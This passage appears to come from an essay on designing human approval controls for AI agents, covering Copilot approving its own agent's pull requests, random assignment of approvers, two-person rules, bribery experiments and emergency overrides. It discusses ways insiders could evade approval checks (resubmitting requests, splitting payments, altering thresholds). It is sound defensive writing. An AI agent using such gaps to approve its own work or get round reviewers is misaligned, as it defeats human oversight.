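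In some projects, the other reviewer no longer has to be human. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot give approvals that count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent.

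With these features, one developer might be able to have Copilot both write a change and give the approval the change needs. It's unclear from GitHub's two announcements whether Copilot's approval counts in that case, so an administrator should test this before turning the feature on. Restricting Copilot's approvals to low-risk files, such as documentation, would limit the damage either way. The administrator who makes these choices shouldn't be the developer whose changes they affect.

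Excluding the requester leaves the question of who picks the approver. Suppose that 1% of staff would knowingly approve a fraud, independently of each other, and that Ana wants to steal money. If she can choose among nine colleagues, the chance that at least one of them would help is:

1 − 0.99⁹ = 8.6%

If the software assigns one of the nine at random, the chance is 1%. The 8.6% is an upper limit, because Ana has to know which colleague to ask, and asking an honest one could expose her. But people who have worked together for years may have a fair idea of whom to ask.

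Ana could recover most of the advantage if she could withdraw and resubmit a request until the software assigned it to her accomplice. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the same approver, and the log should include withdrawn requests.

Ana may not need an accomplice, since an honest colleague might approve the payment without noticing anything wrong. This table combines both possibilities. The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, and the other rates are illustrative.

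| Share of frauds an honest approver catches | Fraud succeeds if Ana chooses | Fraud succeeds if software assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 88% | 87% |
| 70% | 36% | 31% |
| 95% | 13% | 6% |

Assignment makes almost no difference when approvers are inattentive, but it cuts Ana's chance of success by more than half when they are very good. The table understates the benefit of assignment, because without it Ana could choose the colleague who reads least carefully.

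A randomly assigned approver may know nothing about the supplier. The software should therefore pick at random from people qualified to judge the request, even if there are only three or four of them.

### When two approvals are worth having

An organisation can require more than one approval for serious actions. NIST's catalogue includes dual authorisation for deleting backups and wiping storage media, where one dishonest or careless person could do permanent damage.

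In June 2025, AWS introduced a version of this control, called multi-party approval, so that customers could recover backups from an isolated vault even if they had lost access to the account that owned it (AWS, 2025). No one can open the backups alone. *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a team of *N* approvers, *M* of whom must approve a protected operation before it can run. The operation then runs automatically with the requester's permissions.

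AI companies use two-person controls to protect their models. When Anthropic tightened security for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, would need authorisation from two parties. This control suits weights because nobody can reliably recover a stolen copy.

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match before an organisation acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Its explanatory text allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. The rule is mainly meant to prevent mistaken matches, so it isn't a full separation of duties.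 It covers only biometric identification, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary invoice agent. Like the rest of Article 14, it hasn't taken effect yet.

How much a second approver adds depends on how good each one is. If two people each catch 13.6% of bad actions, and their errors are independent, together they catch:

1 − 0.864² = 25%

They would still let through three out of four. It would take 16 such people to catch 90%, whereas two people who each caught 70% would together catch 91%.

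Even 25% may be too high. Two people looking at the same screen tend to miss the same things, as auto mode and Anthropic's testers did. Each may also read less carefully because the other is there. If knowing about a second approver lowered each person's catch rate from 13.6% to about 7%, the pair would catch no more than one person working alone. The Frontier Model Forum raises the concern that approvals people click through create an illusion of oversight, and a second name on a payment could make that illusion more convincing.

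A second approver is more useful if they check something different from the first. If a supplier's bank account has changed, for example, one person could check the payment request against the invoice while the other phones the supplier to confirm the change.

The voting rule also matters. Companies often add spare approvers so that holidays don't hold up work, but this can undo the benefit of requiring two approvals. Suppose each approver misses 30% of bad payments and refuses 10% of good ones, like the clerk in the earlier example, and is available within an hour 80% of the time. The error rates below assume that everyone asked responds and that errors are independent.

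| Rule | Bad payments approved | Good payments refused | Enough people available within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Two named approvers, who must both agree | 9% | 19% | 64% |
| Any two approvals from a team of four | 35% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Software picks two available people from the four, who must both agree | 9% | 19% | 97% |

Requiring approval from any two of four people lets more bad payments through than a single approver does, because the payment goes ahead even if the other two refuse. Having the software pick two available people avoids this weakness and is just as fast. A company that prefers to ask the whole team could stop the payment and investigate if anyone refuses.

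### Whether two people are harder to corrupt

All these calculations treat people as independent, which is doubtful when they can talk to each other. Economists have used bribery games played for small sums to test the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to take part in a decision.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found two officials to be more corruptible than one. The experiment had 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a client could offer an official a bribe. The official could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or return the favour. Returning the favour earned the client 16 units and cost the official 4, while other participants or a charity lost 24. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned corruption.

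Some clients faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. The two officials first decided separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's answers and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. The deal failed if they did not agree after that, so either official could veto it.

| Who decided | Deals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One official | 25% |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% |
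| Two officials, splitting the bribe | 42% |

If each official had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6% of them. Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out which choices were most profitable. After large bribes, pairs returned the favour more often than individuals did, which cost an official money at once but encouraged the client to keep paying. The officials also argued more persuasively about their own profits than about the harm to others.

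A student experiment suggests that communication is an important part of the problem. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), 177 people played a similar game for snacks and drinks, with new partners in each of five rounds. A bribe worked only if both officials accepted it. Both accepted 25% of the bribes without a chat and 41% after a 30-second chat.

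Individual officials accepted about as often with the chat (52%) as without it (50%). Without the chat, both officials accepted in a quarter of cases, exactly the rate expected if two people who each accept half the time decide independently. Talking helped them settle on the same answer. They also agreed to refuse more often, in 38% of cases compared with 25% without the chat.

Horten's result is weaker evidence than Schikora's. The harm to society in the experiment was tearing up a blank sheet of paper, and the statistical test seems to treat repeated decisions by the same people as independent. The experiment also had no version with a single official, so it can't show whether two officials are better than one.

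Other experiments have had mixed results. Horten describes a 2015 study by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany in which groups of three, who could talk to each other, were no less corrupt than individuals. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put two people on the side paying the bribe who, according to Horten, couldn't communicate. Requiring both to agree made no difference in a single round, but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

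These games had little in common with approving an agent's payments. Participants risked losing a few euros or a snack, while a real insider risks dismissal or prison. The bribe in the games also went openly to both officials, whereas an insider would first have to reveal the plan to a colleague who might report it. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that a second approver increases fraud at work, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that the second approver acts as an independent check.

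Partners in Schikora's experiment stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave them time to build trust. NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating dual authorisation duties to reduce collusion, and random assignment has a similar effect. Approvers could also give their first answers before seeing each other's. Schikora's officials did this too, so it isn't enough alone. But if the log keeps the first answers, an auditor can look into refusals that became approvals after a conversation. Banning conversation would be a mistake, because honest reviewers often need to ask a colleague.

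### Protecting approvals and records

An insider may find it easier to misuse someone else's approval than to corrupt an approver. An approval that stays valid too long is a weakness even if it is tied to the exact action, because a supplier's bank details may have changed since it was given, or the approver may have left the company. AWS's multi-party approval requests expire after 24 hours, and a failure to respond counts as a refusal. On GitHub, new changes to a pull request cancel Copilot's earlier approval, just as they would a person's.

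Whoever controls the approval system could also change who approves. AWS lets an administrator set up an approval team, but once the team is active, it has to approve any change to its members or to the number of approvals needed. Otherwise the administrator could replace honest approvers with friends. The amount above which a person must approve an invoice agent's payments needs the same protection, since raising it from €5,000 to €50,000 would exempt most of the payments that people now review. Software should also add up payments to the same account over several days, so that nobody can avoid review by splitting a large payment into small ones.

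People who manage staff accounts can also misuse approvals, because they can reset an approver's password and sign in as that person. AWS (2026) added a safeguard against this in February 2026. Approvers now have to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address, and they have 10 minutes and at most three attempts to do so. This works only if the administrator cannot read the approver's email, so a company should have different people manage staff accounts and email.

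Approvers shouldn't be able to carry out the action outside the approval process. One design in AWS's guide to human approval gives reviewers a separate application that holds the credentials for resuming the agent's work, so they can answer requests without direct access to the underlying system.

The company must prevent everyone whose conduct the log records from altering or deleting it, including approvers, the administrators who control access, and the agent. AWS advises recording the reviewer's identity, when they received and answered the request, the operation, their decision and any escalation. The company should also record who gave the agent its task, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer approved their own request.

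Somebody also has to read the log. If software assigns Ana's requests at random among nine colleagues, each should receive about one in nine. If Ben has approved 15 of her last 20, either the assignment is faulty or someone has found a way around it. An auditor can do this check in a few minutes without judging any payments, but it won't catch pairs who cheat only once.

### Emergencies, small teams and delay

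The most serious practical objection to dual authorisation is that waiting for a second person can do harm. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk before requiring dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. An agent that controls a pump or manages a hospital's computer systems may have to act before two people are available to approve the action.

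NIST's catalogue allows an audited override, which lets designated people bypass the normal controls when there is a threat to life or to an organisation's critical functions. The organisation must define the conditions beforehand and record each use. Emergency accounts can also skip the usual authorisation, but under NIST's controls, software disables or removes them after a set period so that closing them doesn't depend on an administrator remembering. Accounts of last resort, such as a local login for when the network is down, are exempt from this removal.

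An insider can falsely claim that there is an emergency, so emergency override powers need their own limits. Each use of the override should immediately alert other people, one of whom should review the case the next day. It also helps to separate the power to stop an action from the power to start one. Any member of staff could be allowed to pause the invoice agent or hold a payment, since both are easy to undo. One person acting alone might also be allowed to pay an existing supplier up to €2,000 for an urgent repair. But nobody should be able to change bank details alone on the grounds of urgency, because fraudsters commonly use urgency as a pretext.

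Small teams have too few people to fill four roles. The documentation for the device that Nash and Poland studied suggested that small companies could let the manager who chooses the officers also serve as one. Object-based separation needs fewer people, since two people can approve each other's requests. Random assignment adds little protection in a small firm. If Ana can choose between two colleagues, her chance of finding an accomplice is 2%, compared with 1% if the software picks the approver. The greater risk is that two people who always approve each other's payments will stop reading them or start colluding.

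A person who works alone can't separate duties. If a rule required another reviewer, a solo developer couldn't merge Copilot's changes and would probably turn the rule off. The lack of separation matters less if nobody else has anything at stake. If clients' money is involved, an outside accountant can act as auditor, and a bank can impose a daily limit or a waiting period for new payees. These measures limit losses or reveal them later, but nobody else checks each payment before it is made.

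Delay is a more ordinary drawback, and companies do give up controls to avoid it. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor and by default waits for a person's approval before running the project's automated workflows on its code, because these may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the wait slows down testing, and GitHub lets administrators remove the approval step despite the risk. Removing it is sensible for a project whose workflows have no access to secrets.

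Some delay comes from approvers who have left or stopped answering, and a company can fix this without weakening the control. AWS considers an approver inactive after two or more missed requests. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show whether everyone on a team is still reachable. These tests measure only whether people respond, so an approver who approves every request within a minute will pass.

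The remaining delay is easier to accept if few actions need two people. At ten payments a day, the invoice company could require two approvals only for changes to the approval rules, payments above €20,000 to new or changed accounts, and deletions of financial records. If that came to three requests a week, the second approver would have time to phone the supplier before answering each one.
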